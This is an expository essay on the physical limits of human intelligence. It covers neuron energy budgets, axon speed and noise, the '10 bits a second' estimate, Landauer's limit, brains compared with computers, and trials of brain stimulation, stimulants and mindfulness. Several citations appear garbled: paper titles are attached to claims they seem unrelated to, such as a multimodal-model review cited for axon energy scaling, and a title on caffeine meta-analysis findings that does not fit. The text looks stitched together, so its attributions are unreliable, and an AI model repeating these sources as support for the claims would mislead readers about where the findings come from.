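More neurons also need more energy. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, compared six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and found that the energy used per neuron varied by only 40 percent. A brain's energy use is therefore roughly proportional to its number of neurons. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and uses about 20 watts, or 410 kilocalories a day, so doubling the number of neurons would take roughly another 410 kilocalories a day.

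This would be a serious burden for a gorilla, which may already spend eight hours a day looking for food. Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors could feed larger brains only because they learned to cook, which makes more of the energy in food available. Archaeologists disagree about whether cooking began early enough for that. Either way, people today can get 410 kilocalories from a large sandwich, so the brain's need for energy limited our ancestors much more than it limits us.

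### Faster signals

A signal that travels at 10 metres a second takes 10 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres of brain. A thicker axon would carry it faster, and so would one coated in myelin, a fatty insulation that covers many long axons.

In an axon without myelin, signal speed rises with the square root of the diameter, so doubling the speed takes four times the diameter and 16 times the cross-section. In a myelinated axon, speed is proportional to diameter, so doubling the speed takes twice the diameter and four times the cross-section. Scientific American's rule that doubling an axon's width makes it only about 40 percent faster is therefore right for axons without myelin, but it understates the gain for the brain's main long-distance connections, which are myelinated.

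Thickening axons speeds up signals but also enlarges the brain, which offsets part of the gain. Suppose myelinated axons take up 40 percent of a brain and all of them become thick enough to carry signals twice as fast. At their original length, they would need four times the space. The brain would grow to fit them, and the longer distances would lengthen the axons, which would then take up still more space. If the rest of the brain stayed the same size, the whole brain would end up almost three times as large, with distances 42 percent longer. Signals would then cross it only 1.4 times as fast as before.

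Thickening only a few axons would take up much less space. In the same brain, doubling the speed of 1 percent of the long-distance axons would require only about 1 percent more space. Large mammals may rely on something like this. Mammals' brains differ several thousandfold in volume, but their electrical rhythms have similar frequencies (Jiang, 2026, *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*). The neuroscientists Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer suggest that a small number of thick, fast axons make up for the extra distance in larger brains.

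An axon can also carry more signals per second, but this takes even more space and energy. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a review of human and machine cognition, reports that axon volume and energy use rise with the square of the signalling rate. An axon that carries twice as many signals therefore uses as much space and energy as four ordinary ones, though two ordinary ones could carry the same number of signals. This favours many thin, slow axons over a few busy ones.

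### Denser packing

Smaller neurons and thinner axons would shorten every path in the brain, but heat limits how small they can be. Ion channels are so small that heat sometimes opens them by accident. In a thick axon, one accidental opening makes no difference, because the current from a single channel barely changes the voltage. A thin axon has fewer channels and a higher resistance, so the same current changes the voltage much more. That change can open neighbouring channels and start a spike that the neuron didn't send.

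Relative noise falls only with the square root of the number of channels. *Homeostatic regulation of neuronal function* explains that halving the noise takes four times as many channels, along with more pumps and mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy. Channels that needed a stronger push to open would also be less noisy, but they would take more energy to operate.

In *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, Faisal and Laughlin simulated individual ion channels and found that axons more than 0.5 micrometres thick carry spikes reliably. The lower limit on axon thickness is less certain. *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability* cites a limit of 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres from work by Faisal and colleagues, while Laughlin told Scientific American that axons become "impossibly noisy" at 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres. He estimated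 that the brain's thinnest axons already produce about six accidental spikes a second, and that slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

These figures come mostly from calculations. Direct measurements are difficult because researchers have to record from two connected neurons at once, and they can rarely find such a pair more than half a millimetre apart. Over that distance, noise changes a spike's arrival time by only about a tenth of a millisecond.

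Cell bodies also become unreliable when they are too small. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* describes simulations in which compartments less than 5 micrometres across fired by accident more than ten times a second. They also had too little room for the mitochondria needed to power the spikes. Larger neurons are faster and more reliable but, according to *Solving difficult problems creatively*, less energy-efficient.

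### More activity

Only a small part of the brain can be very active at any moment, although the popular idea that people use only a small part of it is wrong. The brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight and uses about 20 percent of its energy. According to *The restless brain*, concentrating on a task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5 percent, which is under one watt. Most of its energy goes to activity that continues whatever a person is doing.

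In their much-cited paper *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001), Attwell and Laughlin estimated that 47 percent of the energy used for signaling in rodent grey matter goes to spikes, 34 percent to their effects on receiving neurons, and 13 percent to maintaining the resting voltage.

In 2003, Peter Lennie used a similar approach to estimate how active the human cortex could be. According to his figures, quoted by the research group AI Impacts, each spike takes 2.2 billion molecules of ATP, which carries energy in cells, and the cortex has 19 billion neurons. The available energy would then support an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or about one every six seconds. If a busy neuron fires at least 16 times a second, no more than 1 percent of neurons can be busy at once.

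Spikes now appear to use less energy than Attwell and Laughlin estimated. They based their estimate on the squid giant axon, which *Synapses* describes as less efficient than the myelinated axons of vertebrates. In the updated rodent budget cited by *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*, a spike uses about 120 million molecules of ATP. Spikes account for only about 20 percent of the energy, while their effects on receiving neurons account for 50 percent. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design of the cerebral cortex* also concludes that synapses use the most energy, partly because the early calculations underestimated how often a spike releases transmitter.

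Lennie's estimate of 1 percent may therefore be too low, but the limit remains, because every spike still leads to activity at many synapses. If 70 percent of the brain's energy use rises with the firing rate, doubling the average rate would take it from 20 watts to 34. The blood would have to deliver the extra fuel and oxygen and carry away the extra heat.

More neural activity might not improve thinking. In an epileptic seizure, huge numbers of neurons fire together, and the person thinks worse or loses consciousness. The larger energy savings may come from sending fewer signals, since Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that communication between neurons in the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy as computation.

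### Brain differences and test scores

If size, wiring and the properties of neurons limit intelligence, people who differ in them should differ in test scores. The evidence is best for size. In 2019, Nave and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and test scores in more than 13,000 British adults, close to the 0.24 from the meta-analysis mentioned earlier. Lee and colleagues found in the same year that the sibling with the larger brain tends to score higher than their brother or sister, so family background doesn't explain the whole correlation.

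If brain volume and IQ have a correlation of 0.2, an increase of one standard deviation in volume, or roughly 10 percent, would add at most 3 IQ points. At that rate, raising IQ from 100 to 145 would take a brain two and a half times as large, though nobody knows whether the relation would hold that far outside the normal range. Volume is clearly not the only factor, since men's brains are about 10 percent larger than women's on average, but their average IQs are about the same.

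The evidence linking efficient brain wiring to intelligence is weaker than it once looked. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes a 2009 study in which van den Heuvel and colleagues used brain scans to estimate how many intermediate areas signals pass through between one brain area and another. People with shorter paths had higher IQs, with a correlation of about 0.5, but the study had only 19 participants. In 2018, Kruschwitz and colleagues tested more than 1,000 people and found no relation between this kind of network efficiency and intelligence. The Scientific American article also cites a study of working memory that had only 29 participants. Small studies often exaggerate correlations, because only a large correlation stands out from chance in a small group.

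In 2018, Goriounova and colleagues studied living neurons in tissue that surgeons had removed while treating a few dozen people for epilepsy or tumours. Patients with higher IQs had neurons with longer, more complex dendrites, the branches that receive signals, and dendrite size accounted for about a quarter of the variation in IQ. Their neurons also kept producing fast spikes when they fired repeatedly. But in the same year, Genç and colleagues estimated branching from brain scans of several hundred healthy people and found less branching in people with higher intelligence scores. The two methods measure different things, so both results could be right, but they don't make it clear how to design a better neuron.

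### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that the human brain outputs only about 10 bits of information a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fast typist reaches about this rate by producing ten characters a second, because English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit.

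People process information slowly even when finger speed isn't the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. Identifying one of the cube's possible positions takes about 65 bits, and a record holder took 5.5 seconds to inspect the cube, which is about 12 bits a second.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
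| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |

"Ten" is evidently a round number. The figure for speech counts sounds, and *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025), a comparison of human and animal communication, gives only about 13 bits a second when counting words. At the low end, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, found a capacity of 3 to 4 bits a second for selecting what to process. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published by an implant company, puts the overall bottleneck at less than 50 bits a second.

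All these rates are tiny compared with the 1.6 billion bits a second that the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit. Zheng and Meister think much of the gap exists because people can pursue only one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Zheng and Meister suggest that this limit began with simple animals that had to steer towards food and could go in only one direction at a time, though this is untested. They do not think noisy neurons explain the gap, because a single neuron can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as a whole person, and one fibre of the optic nerve can signal an event to within a millisecond.

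The main objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, but he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Jiang similarly points out that the measure counts only choices that affect the outcome. With a Rubik's cube, it counts the choice of each turn but not the fine control of each finger. Jiang considers it an open question whether people have a faster inner stream of thoughts that never shows in their behaviour.

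The rate of 10 bits a second measures how fast people choose, not how well, so it is not a limit on intelligence. A beginner and a grandmaster who each choose among 32 equally likely moves both produce five bits per move. The rate matters more for learning. At 10 bits a second, a person who never slept would take in about 4 gigabytes in 100 years, while Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses could store up to 50 terabytes. If both figures are roughly right, a lifetime is far too short to fill the brain's storage.

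### Light and heat

The fastest axons carry signals at about 120 metres a second. Light travels 2.5 million times as fast in a vacuum, and about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre. A signal moving at 10 metres a second takes 10 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres of brain, and in that time light in a fibre travels 2,000 kilometres. A computer the size of a large country could therefore send signals between its parts as quickly as a brain sends them from one side to the other.

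Physics also sets a minimum for energy. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The brain uses far more energy than Landauer's limit. By Attwell and Laughlin's figures, releasing one packet of transmitter and responding to it takes about 160,000 molecules of ATP, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, which is nearly five million times the limit. A spike takes 120 million molecules, and the energy they supply is over three billion times the limit.

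These ratios exaggerate how wasteful the brain is, because a synaptic event does more than erase a bit. It helps send a message from one place to another, and the message has to stand out from random fluctuations. Reliability alone raises the minimum energy. If the chance that heat flips a stored bit is e^(−E/kT), keeping that chance to one in 10¹⁵ takes about 50 times Landauer's limit. Measured against this higher minimum, the ratio is still about 90,000.

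### How close brains are to the best possible

Yudkowsky argued from similar figures in 2008 that a brain could physically run a million times as fast without being shrunk or cooled. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell disagreed in *Brain Efficiency* (2022), arguing that most of the energy the brain appears to waste is needed to move information. By his calculations, moving bits along ordinary wires takes so much energy that the brain is close to the practical optimum. Critics replied that his figure for wires was not a physical limit, since optical fibre uses far less energy to carry bits over long distances.

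There is better evidence that brains are close to the best that neurons can do. The thinnest axons are near the size at which noise makes them useless. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that a spike lets in only 25 percent more sodium than the theoretical minimum. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth says that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have the same basic arrangement of circuits for tasks such as vision and memory, which suggests a mature design. But this similarity may show only which designs evolution can reach. Laughlin doubts that brains have a hard limit like the speed of light and expects diminishing returns instead.

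Comparing brains with today's computers doesn't settle the dispute. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ simple arithmetic operations a second on 700 watts. Each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 50 times as much as a synaptic event, and newer chips need less. Nobody knows how many operations one synaptic event is equivalent to, so these figures can't show which is more efficient overall. But a computer can be less efficient than a brain and still do more, because it can use far more power. The largest AI data centres draw about a gigawatt, as much as 50 million brains.

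### Skulls, neurons and computers in general

Some limits would disappear if people had larger heads, others apply to any brain made of neurons, and a few apply to every computer.

| Limit on the human brain | Where it comes from | In a computer |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.4 kilograms | Skull and birth | Can fill a warehouse |
| About 20 watts | Food and blood supply | About a gigawatt in the largest data centres |
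| Signals no faster than about 120 metres a second | Neurons | About 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
| Wires no thinner than about 0.1 micrometres | Ion channels | Less than 0.02 micrometres on advanced chips |
| At least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit | Physics | The same at the same temperature |

A larger skull would make room for more neurons, but it would also lengthen the connections between them. It would not make axons much faster or ion channels less noisy, and people would probably still think about one thing at a time. These limits allow small improvements, but a large one is harder to imagine without reorganising the brain or adding parts that are not neurons.

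Computers avoid the limits of skulls and neurons, but they still face a trade-off between size and speed. The total amount of computation that physics allows is no practical obstacle. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculates that the whole universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations so far. Distance and heat impose much tighter limits. A machine that did everything a brain does a million times as fast would have to coordinate its parts in 10 nanoseconds instead of 10 milliseconds, and in that time a signal in optical fibre travels only two metres. The machine would therefore have to fit in a small room. If each operation took as much energy as it does in the brain, it would release 20 megawatts of heat there, as much as 10,000 electric kettles. It would need far more efficient parts, or it would have to spread out and run more slowly.

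## Brain stimulation and drugs

Drugs and electric currents can change how an adult's existing neurons behave, although they can't add neurons or make axons faster. Researchers can test the effects within hours. Some of these treatments improve healthy people's performance on particular tests, usually by a few tenths of a standard deviation at most. The gains are often larger in people who are tired or who started with low scores.

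### What stimulation does to neurons

The cheapest method sends a current of 1 or 2 milliamps between electrodes on the scalp. Most of the current flows through the skin without entering the skull. In 2017, Huang and colleagues measured the electric field inside the heads of epilepsy patients, using electrodes that surgeons had implanted. A current of 2 milliamps produced a field of at most about 0.8 volts per metre. That shifts the voltage across a neuron's membrane by 0.1 or 0.2 millivolts, while a resting neuron needs a shift of about 15 millivolts to spike. The current is therefore too weak to make a resting neuron spike, but it can affect one that is already close to spiking.

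A direct current flows steadily one way and keeps some neurons slightly closer to spiking. An alternating current reverses many times a second, moving neurons closer to spiking and then further from it. According to *Transcranial alternating current stimulation in affecting cognitive impairment in psychiatric disorders*, this alternation influences when the neurons spike. Researchers usually match the current's frequency to one of the brain's own rhythms, such as theta (4 to 8 cycles a second) or gamma (above about 30).

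Random-noise stimulation applies a randomly varying current. Noise is a problem in thin axons, but a little of it can help a neuron respond to a weak signal. If the signal falls just short of the level that makes the neuron spike, added noise will sometimes raise it above that level.

Magnetic stimulation is much stronger. A coil held against the head produces brief magnetic pulses, which pass through the skull and create currents that make neurons spike. A pulse over the thumb area of the motor cortex makes the thumb twitch. The pulses weaken quickly with depth, so they mainly affect the brain's outer layers. Focused ultrasound can reach deeper because its sound waves converge on a spot a few millimetres wide. The pressure probably opens some ion channels, though researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Implanted electrodes stimulate deep areas directly but require brain surgery.

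### Direct current

A good trial compares real stimulation with a sham that feels the same. In *Human neuronal excitation/inhibition balance explains and predicts neurostimulation induced learning benefits*, for example, the real current ran for 20 minutes and the sham for 30 seconds, long enough to make the skin tingle.

Arar, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Prefrontal tDCS fails to modulate memory retrieval in younger and older adults*, gave 150 younger and 91 older adults one session of real or sham direct current, with the electrode over the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is important for working memory. They had registered in advance their prediction that the current would improve memory. It improved neither long-term nor working memory in either age group.

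A trial of 150 people in two equal groups has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.46 standard deviations but would usually miss an effect of 0.2. The result is therefore evidence against a moderate benefit from a single session, but not against a small one.

Wang and colleagues made the high-profile claim that direct current over the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, lets people hold more visual items in mind. Jiang, Jones and von Bastian tested this in a second preregistered trial, reported in *TDCS over PPC or DLPFC does not improve visual working memory capacity*, and found no such improvement.

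The evidence for attention is somewhat better. *Effects of publicly available non-invasive brain stimulation on attentional functions*, a meta-analysis of 58 randomised trials in healthy adults, reports an average effect size of 0.24. It also found signs that trials with disappointing results were less likely to be published, so the true effect is probably smaller.

### Alternating current and memory

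The most striking results come from Robert Reinhart's group at Boston University. In 2019, Reinhart and Nguyen applied synchronized theta currents to the frontal and temporal lobes of people aged 60 to 76. After 25 minutes of stimulation, the participants were more accurate at a working-memory task, and *Theta-gamma-coupling as predictor of working memory performance* reports that the improvement lasted at least another 50 minutes.

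*Long-lasting, dissociable improvements in working memory and long-term memory in older adults* (Grover, Wen and colleagues, 2022) describes the same group's later test of repeated sessions. Sixty people aged 65 to 88 memorised lists of 20 words during 20 minutes of real or sham stimulation on each of four days. Gamma current over the prefrontal cortex improved recall of words from the start of the list, which depends more on long-term memory. Theta current over the parietal cortex improved recall of words from the end, which depends more on working memory.

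A month later, both groups were still about 0.7 standard deviations ahead of the sham group. (The paper gives 0.98 for the theta group, but its test statistic implies 0.71.) In a second experiment, with 60 other people, Grover and colleagues swapped the two frequencies and found no improvement, which makes a placebo effect unlikely. A third experiment, with 30 people, reproduced the main result but had no sham group.

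The gains were narrow, because people who improved at one end of the list did not improve significantly at the other. Each group also had just 20 people, and a trial that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 or larger, so 0.7 is probably an overestimate.

No other laboratory seems to have published an exact replication of the four-day study, and similar trials have had mixed results. Ehrhardt, Lodema and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-site theta stimulation modulates connectivity, but not sequence memory in older adults*, stimulated frontal and parietal areas together in 44 people. The two areas became more closely synchronised, but overall the participants were no better at remembering the order of pictures. Ociepka, Chinta and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of the theta-frequency transcranial electrical stimulation for recall, attention control*, tested 62 young adults on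 three working-memory tasks and found no benefit. Chitic, Zdravkov and colleagues (2026), in *Theta Transcranial Alternating Current Stimulation Over the Dorsomedial Prefrontal Cortex*, tested long-term memory in 33 people and also found no benefit.

*Gamma tACS over the prefrontal and parietal cortices enhances episodic memory performance* (Honma and Nomura, 2026) reports better memory for words in young adults, but had only 17 people in each group. In *Long-term effects of bifrontal transcranial alternating current stimulation on verbal working memory*, Raviv, Mashal and Meiron (2025) gave 30 people five sessions of real or sham stimulation. Working memory was better four weeks later but not immediately afterwards, which is odd and needs to be replicated. In *Physiology-inspired bifocal fronto-parietal tACS for working memory enhancement*, stimulating two areas made older people faster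 but usually less accurate, so they may have just become less careful.

Combining the trials has not settled whether stimulation works. *Effect of theta-transcranial alternating current stimulation on working memory performance* (Hou, Mao and Zhang, 2025) combined 21 studies of healthy adults and found an average effect of 0.41. After a standard correction for missing studies, the effect fell to 0.08 and was no longer significant. The correction is rough, but missing studies are a serious possibility in this field. A 2023 meta-analysis by Reinhart's group found that alternating current moderately improved many abilities, but 98 of its 102 studies were not preregistered, according to Scientific American's *Does Brain Stimulation Boost Memory and Focus?*. The neurologist Alvaro Pascual-Leone objected that the analysis combined treatments too different to average.

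### Random noise and learning mathematics

Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation*, tested stimulation on a task closer to schoolwork. Seventy-two young adults practised unfamiliar arithmetic problems for 30 minutes a day over five days, solving some by applying a rule and memorising the answers to others. A third received random noise stimulation over the prefrontal cortex, a third received it over the parietal cortex, and a third received sham stimulation.

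Prefrontal stimulation made people faster at applying the rule, but not at recalling memorised answers. Parietal stimulation had no significant effect on either. At first, the prefrontal group solved problems about half a second faster than the sham group, which took around three seconds. By the fifth day, its estimated lead was only one or two tenths of a second. This narrowing was not quite statistically significant, but if it is real, stimulation did more to speed up people's improvement than to raise the level they eventually reached.

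The stimulation mainly helped people whose frontal and parietal activity was weakly coordinated before the training. Similar people in the sham group learned slowly. Stimulation may have harmed people whose coordination increased during the week, though this finding comes from subdividing already small groups. Zacharopoulos and colleagues suspect that the current improved sustained attention. They found no evidence that it improved working memory, and they did not test how long the gain lasted.

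Other trials of random noise are less encouraging. *Effects of Transcranial Random Noise Stimulation On Cognitive Functions in Healthy Adults* (2026), a meta-analysis of 13 trials with 403 participants, reports an average effect of 0.17, not significantly different from zero. The effect was 0.37 when people did the task during stimulation and zero when they did it afterwards, but this difference could also be due to chance.

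### Magnetic pulses, ultrasound and electrodes

Stronger stimulation has not produced clearly better results. In 2014, Wang and colleagues gave 16 people five days of magnetic stimulation to a parietal area connected to the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories. The participants got better at remembering which words went with which faces. In 2020, Hendrikse and colleagues tried a similar course of stimulation and found changes in brain connectivity but no improvement in memory.

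Research on ultrasound is at an earlier stage. Legon and colleagues showed in 2014 that ultrasound aimed at the brain's touch area helped healthy people tell whether one or two points were touching their skin. This shows that ultrasound can improve a brain function, but not that it can improve reasoning.

The evidence on implanted electrodes comes from patients, because surgeons don't implant them in healthy people to make them more intelligent. In 2012, Suthana and colleagues found that stimulating the entorhinal cortex, the main gateway to the hippocampus, improved spatial memory in seven people with epilepsy. In 2016, Jacobs and colleagues tested 49 patients and found that stimulating the same region and the hippocampus made memory worse.

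### Caffeine and prescription stimulants

Caffeine blocks the effects of adenosine, a chemical that builds up while people are awake and makes them sleepy. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, slows the removal of dopamine and noradrenaline, two chemicals that affect motivation and attention. Amphetamine does the same and makes neurons release more dopamine. Modafinil, a treatment for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, also raises dopamine, but researchers understand less about how it works.

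Much of caffeine's apparent benefit comes from ending withdrawal. In 2013, Rogers and colleagues gave caffeine or a placebo to 369 people who had gone without caffeine overnight. Caffeine improved reaction times and recognition memory in regular consumers, but had little effect on either in people who normally consumed little or none.

The prescription drugs have small average effects. In a 2020 meta-analysis of single-dose trials in healthy adults, Roberts and colleagues found an overall effect of 0.21 for methylphenidate and 0.12 for modafinil, and no significant effect for amphetamine. Methylphenidate had its largest effect, 0.43, on recall.

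Reviews disagree about which abilities these drugs improve. *The impact of neuroscience on society* reports that amphetamine and methylphenidate help mainly when people have to remember something after a delay. An earlier meta-analysis, cited in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, found that methylphenidate had some effect on memory but none on attention, whereas Roberts and colleagues found effects on both. *Pills or Push-Ups?* reports that modafinil consistently improves attention but that its effects on memory are unclear.

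Most of these trials used short, simple tests. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a harder problem, in which people had to choose the most valuable set of items within a knapsack's weight limit. Forty people tried it in four sessions, after taking methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine (a form of amphetamine), modafinil or a placebo.

Participants found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change this, but the average value of their knapsacks fell slightly. On methylphenidate they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem and moved six more items in or out, while on dextroamphetamine they spent 19 seconds longer and moved seven more. On all three drugs, each move added less value. Their early choices were also more random, and their first full knapsack contained fewer of the right items.

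In the drift-diffusion model, a cautious person takes longer and makes fewer mistakes. Bowman's participants took longer without becoming more accurate; they were trying harder but less systematically.

People who made unusually productive moves on placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while those who did poorly on placebo tended to rise above it. Random variation alone would weaken the link between performance on placebo and on a drug, but would not reverse it. However, the study had only 40 participants, a small sample for comparing individual responses. The drugs' effects on standard cognitive tests did not predict their effects on the knapsack problem, so a gain on a simple test may be a poor guide to how a drug affects complicated work.

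### Why more is not always better

Neurons can be too active or not active enough. In 2007, Vijayraghavan and colleagues applied a drug that mimics dopamine to neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. A low dose made the neurons more selective about which locations they responded to, but a higher dose suppressed their activity. Performance plotted against dose would rise to a peak and then fall, a pattern psychologists call an inverted U.

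Suppose a person's score is 100 − (x − 10)², where x is the level of some brain chemical and 10 is the best level. Each unit of a drug raises x by 1.

| Level without the drug | Score on no drug | Score on 2 units | Score on 4 units | Score on 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 91 | 99 | 99 | 75 |
| 9 | 99 | 99 | 91 | 51 |
| 10 | 100 | 96 | 84 | 36 |

The first person gains eight points from two units and nothing more from doubling the dose. The third person is already at the peak, so any dose lowers their score. Nobody scores above 100, because the drug changes the level of the chemical but not what the brain can do at the best level. Under Algernon's law, many people are probably already near the peak, since evolution could easily have adjusted the chemical's level.

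This would explain why people who start low often gain the most. The pattern appeared in the mathematics trial, in Grover's older adults and in Bowman's knapsack experiment. It also makes these methods look more like repair than an increase in what the best brains can do.

Stimulation can also improve one ability while impairing another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment in which Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh applied direct current while people learned new symbols for numbers. Stimulating one area helped them learn the symbols but made them worse at using them automatically, and stimulating another area had the opposite effect.

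The brain also adapts to drugs. People who use caffeine regularly get withdrawal symptoms when they stop. In 2013, Gene-Jack Wang and colleagues found that after a year of taking methylphenidate, adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder had about 24 percent more of the dopamine-removing protein that the drug blocks. An adjustment like this would gradually cancel part of the drug's effect.

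### Doubling the dose

Doubling the strength or duration of a direct current can reverse its effect on the brain. In 2013, Batsikadze and colleagues found that a 1-milliamp current made the motor cortex less excitable, while a 2-milliamp current in the same direction made it more excitable. In the same year, Monte-Silva and colleagues found that 13 minutes of current in the opposite direction made the motor cortex more excitable, while 26 minutes made it less excitable.

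The meta-analysis of alternating current by Reinhart's group found that higher intensity was not necessarily better. More sessions may help. Grover's participants improved over the four days, and *Boosting working memory in the elderly* describes a 16-day course of alternating current in which the benefit grew with repetition. Neither trial shows that the benefit would keep growing indefinitely. In the meta-analysis of random noise, sessions of 20 minutes or more did not work significantly better than 10-minute sessions.

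Safety risks limit the other methods. Very strong or rapid magnetic pulses can cause seizures, and intense ultrasound can heat tissue. Higher doses of stimulants can cause anxiety, raise blood pressure and disrupt sleep, which people need to consolidate what they have learned.

### Whether one gain helps to find the next

These methods could in principle be recursive, because the scientists who develop them can also use them. Coffee probably helps some pharmacologists work, but centuries of coffee drinking have not led to a series of ever better stimulants.

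A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose a drug makes every pharmacologist think 5 percent faster, and thinking takes up half the time needed to develop the next drug. The rest goes to manufacturing, recruiting volunteers and waiting for results. By Amdahl's law, development as a whole becomes about 2.4 percent faster, so a ten-year project finishes about three months early. The next drug might well affect the same brain chemicals as the first, and then taking both could push those chemicals past the level at which people think best instead of adding a second gain.

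Each gain would produce a much smaller one. A method that improved originality or the choice of experiments might do better than one that only keeps people awake and focused, but none of these trials found either improvement.

### The case that more is possible

The science writer Sarah Constantin argues that much larger gains may be possible, perhaps with ultrasound, because unusual brains already do remarkable things. For example, some people have developed exceptional artistic, musical or mathematical abilities after a brain injury, and Allan Snyder has tried to induce similar abilities with magnetic pulses. Constantin does not consider Snyder's studies especially strong evidence, and accepts that neither stimulants nor existing magnetic stimulation could plausibly turn anyone into a genius.

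Constantin's more practical proposal is to improve emotions. Most people are calm and clear-headed some of the time, so it should be possible to be that way more often. Less panic, shame and anger might help people think more clearly, even if their underlying ability stayed the same. Electrodes in deep brain areas can already produce strong emotions, and ultrasound might reach those areas without surgery. This could plausibly improve thinking a little, but it would stop helping once emotions no longer got in the way.

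Testing these ideas would take larger trials than most so far. A trial needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and Grover's had 20. To test ultrasound, researchers could aim it at the chosen area in one group and at an unrelated area in another, try several doses, and measure reasoning on unpractised problems immediately and months later. To test the emotional route, they could compare how people perform under pressure and when they are already calm.

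The trial should also include people who already score near the top. If only low scorers improved, the treatment might just be bringing them closer to the level other people already reach. A lasting improvement among the highest scorers, on many kinds of problems they had not practised, would be much better evidence for Constantin's larger hope.

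## Meditation and mental training

Practice is cheaper than drugs or electrical brain stimulation, and its benefits could be recursive. If practice can raise a person's general ability, they can use the extra ability to train better and raise it further. Researchers have run hundreds of trials on whether training improves thinking, but almost none on whether that improvement makes further training more effective.

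### What meditation could change

*The Effect of Mindfulness-based Programs on Cognitive Function in Adults* (Whitfield, Barnhofer and colleagues, 2021) describes the two kinds of sitting meditation that most mindfulness courses teach. In focused attention, a person concentrates on one thing, often the feeling of breathing, and returns to it whenever their mind wanders. In open monitoring, they observe whatever thoughts and sensations come up without holding on to any of them.

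Focused attention is practice at staying on a task, so it might reduce the lapses that ruin a long chain of reasoning. Open monitoring is practice at noticing what one's mind is doing, so it might help people catch slips after making them. Either could help a lot with long problems, even if memory and decision speed stayed the same. Most courses teach both, so trials of them can rarely separate the effects.

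### Trials of mindfulness courses

Whitfield and colleagues combined 45 randomised trials with a total of 2,238 participants. Most courses met weekly for about two months. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

| Comparison or outcome | Effect | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All trials and outcomes | 0.15 | Yes |
| Compared with no course | 0.20 | Yes |
| Compared with a different course | 0.07 | No |
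| Working memory | 0.23 | Yes |
| Attention | 0.12 | No |
| Holding back an automatic response | 0.10 | No |
| Memory for events and word lists | 0.10 | No |
| Reasoning | Not measured | – |

The comparison courses covered subjects such as health or relaxation, usually with the same number of sessions as the meditation courses. People in them also had a teacher, a group and some reason to expect a benefit, so 0.07 is the better estimate of what meditation itself adds. But the difference between 0.07 and 0.20 could be due to chance. The averages leave out one trial that reported an implausible effect of 5.2. Including it would have raised the overall figure from 0.15 to 0.23.

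*Mindfulness enhances cognitive functioning* (Zainal and Newman, 2023), a larger meta-analysis of 111 trials with 9,538 participants, is more favourable. Mindfulness improved working memory, sustained attention and several other abilities, with effect sizes of 0.26 to 0.64 compared with no training and 0.19 to 0.39 compared with other activities. People became more accurate on these tests without getting faster or slower, so they probably hadn't just become more cautious.

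These estimates may still be too high. The effects were larger in trials that analysed only the people who finished, and those who drop out are often the ones who benefit least. The effects were also larger in people with more psychiatric symptoms, so part of the gain may come from restoring impaired thinking rather than enhancing normal thinking.

Large or long trials in healthy older people have been disappointing. In a trial of 585 people that Lenze and colleagues reported in 2022, some participants took a mindfulness course and were asked to practise for an hour a day. According to *Mapping Evidence on the Effectiveness of Mind-Body Interventions and Brain Gym*, the mindfulness groups' memory scores after six months were 0.04 standard deviations lower than the other groups', and the data were hard to reconcile with a benefit above 0.07. *Effects of Meditation Training and Non-Native Language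 Training on Cognition* describes an 18-month trial in which meditation had no effect on memory, attention or overall cognition.

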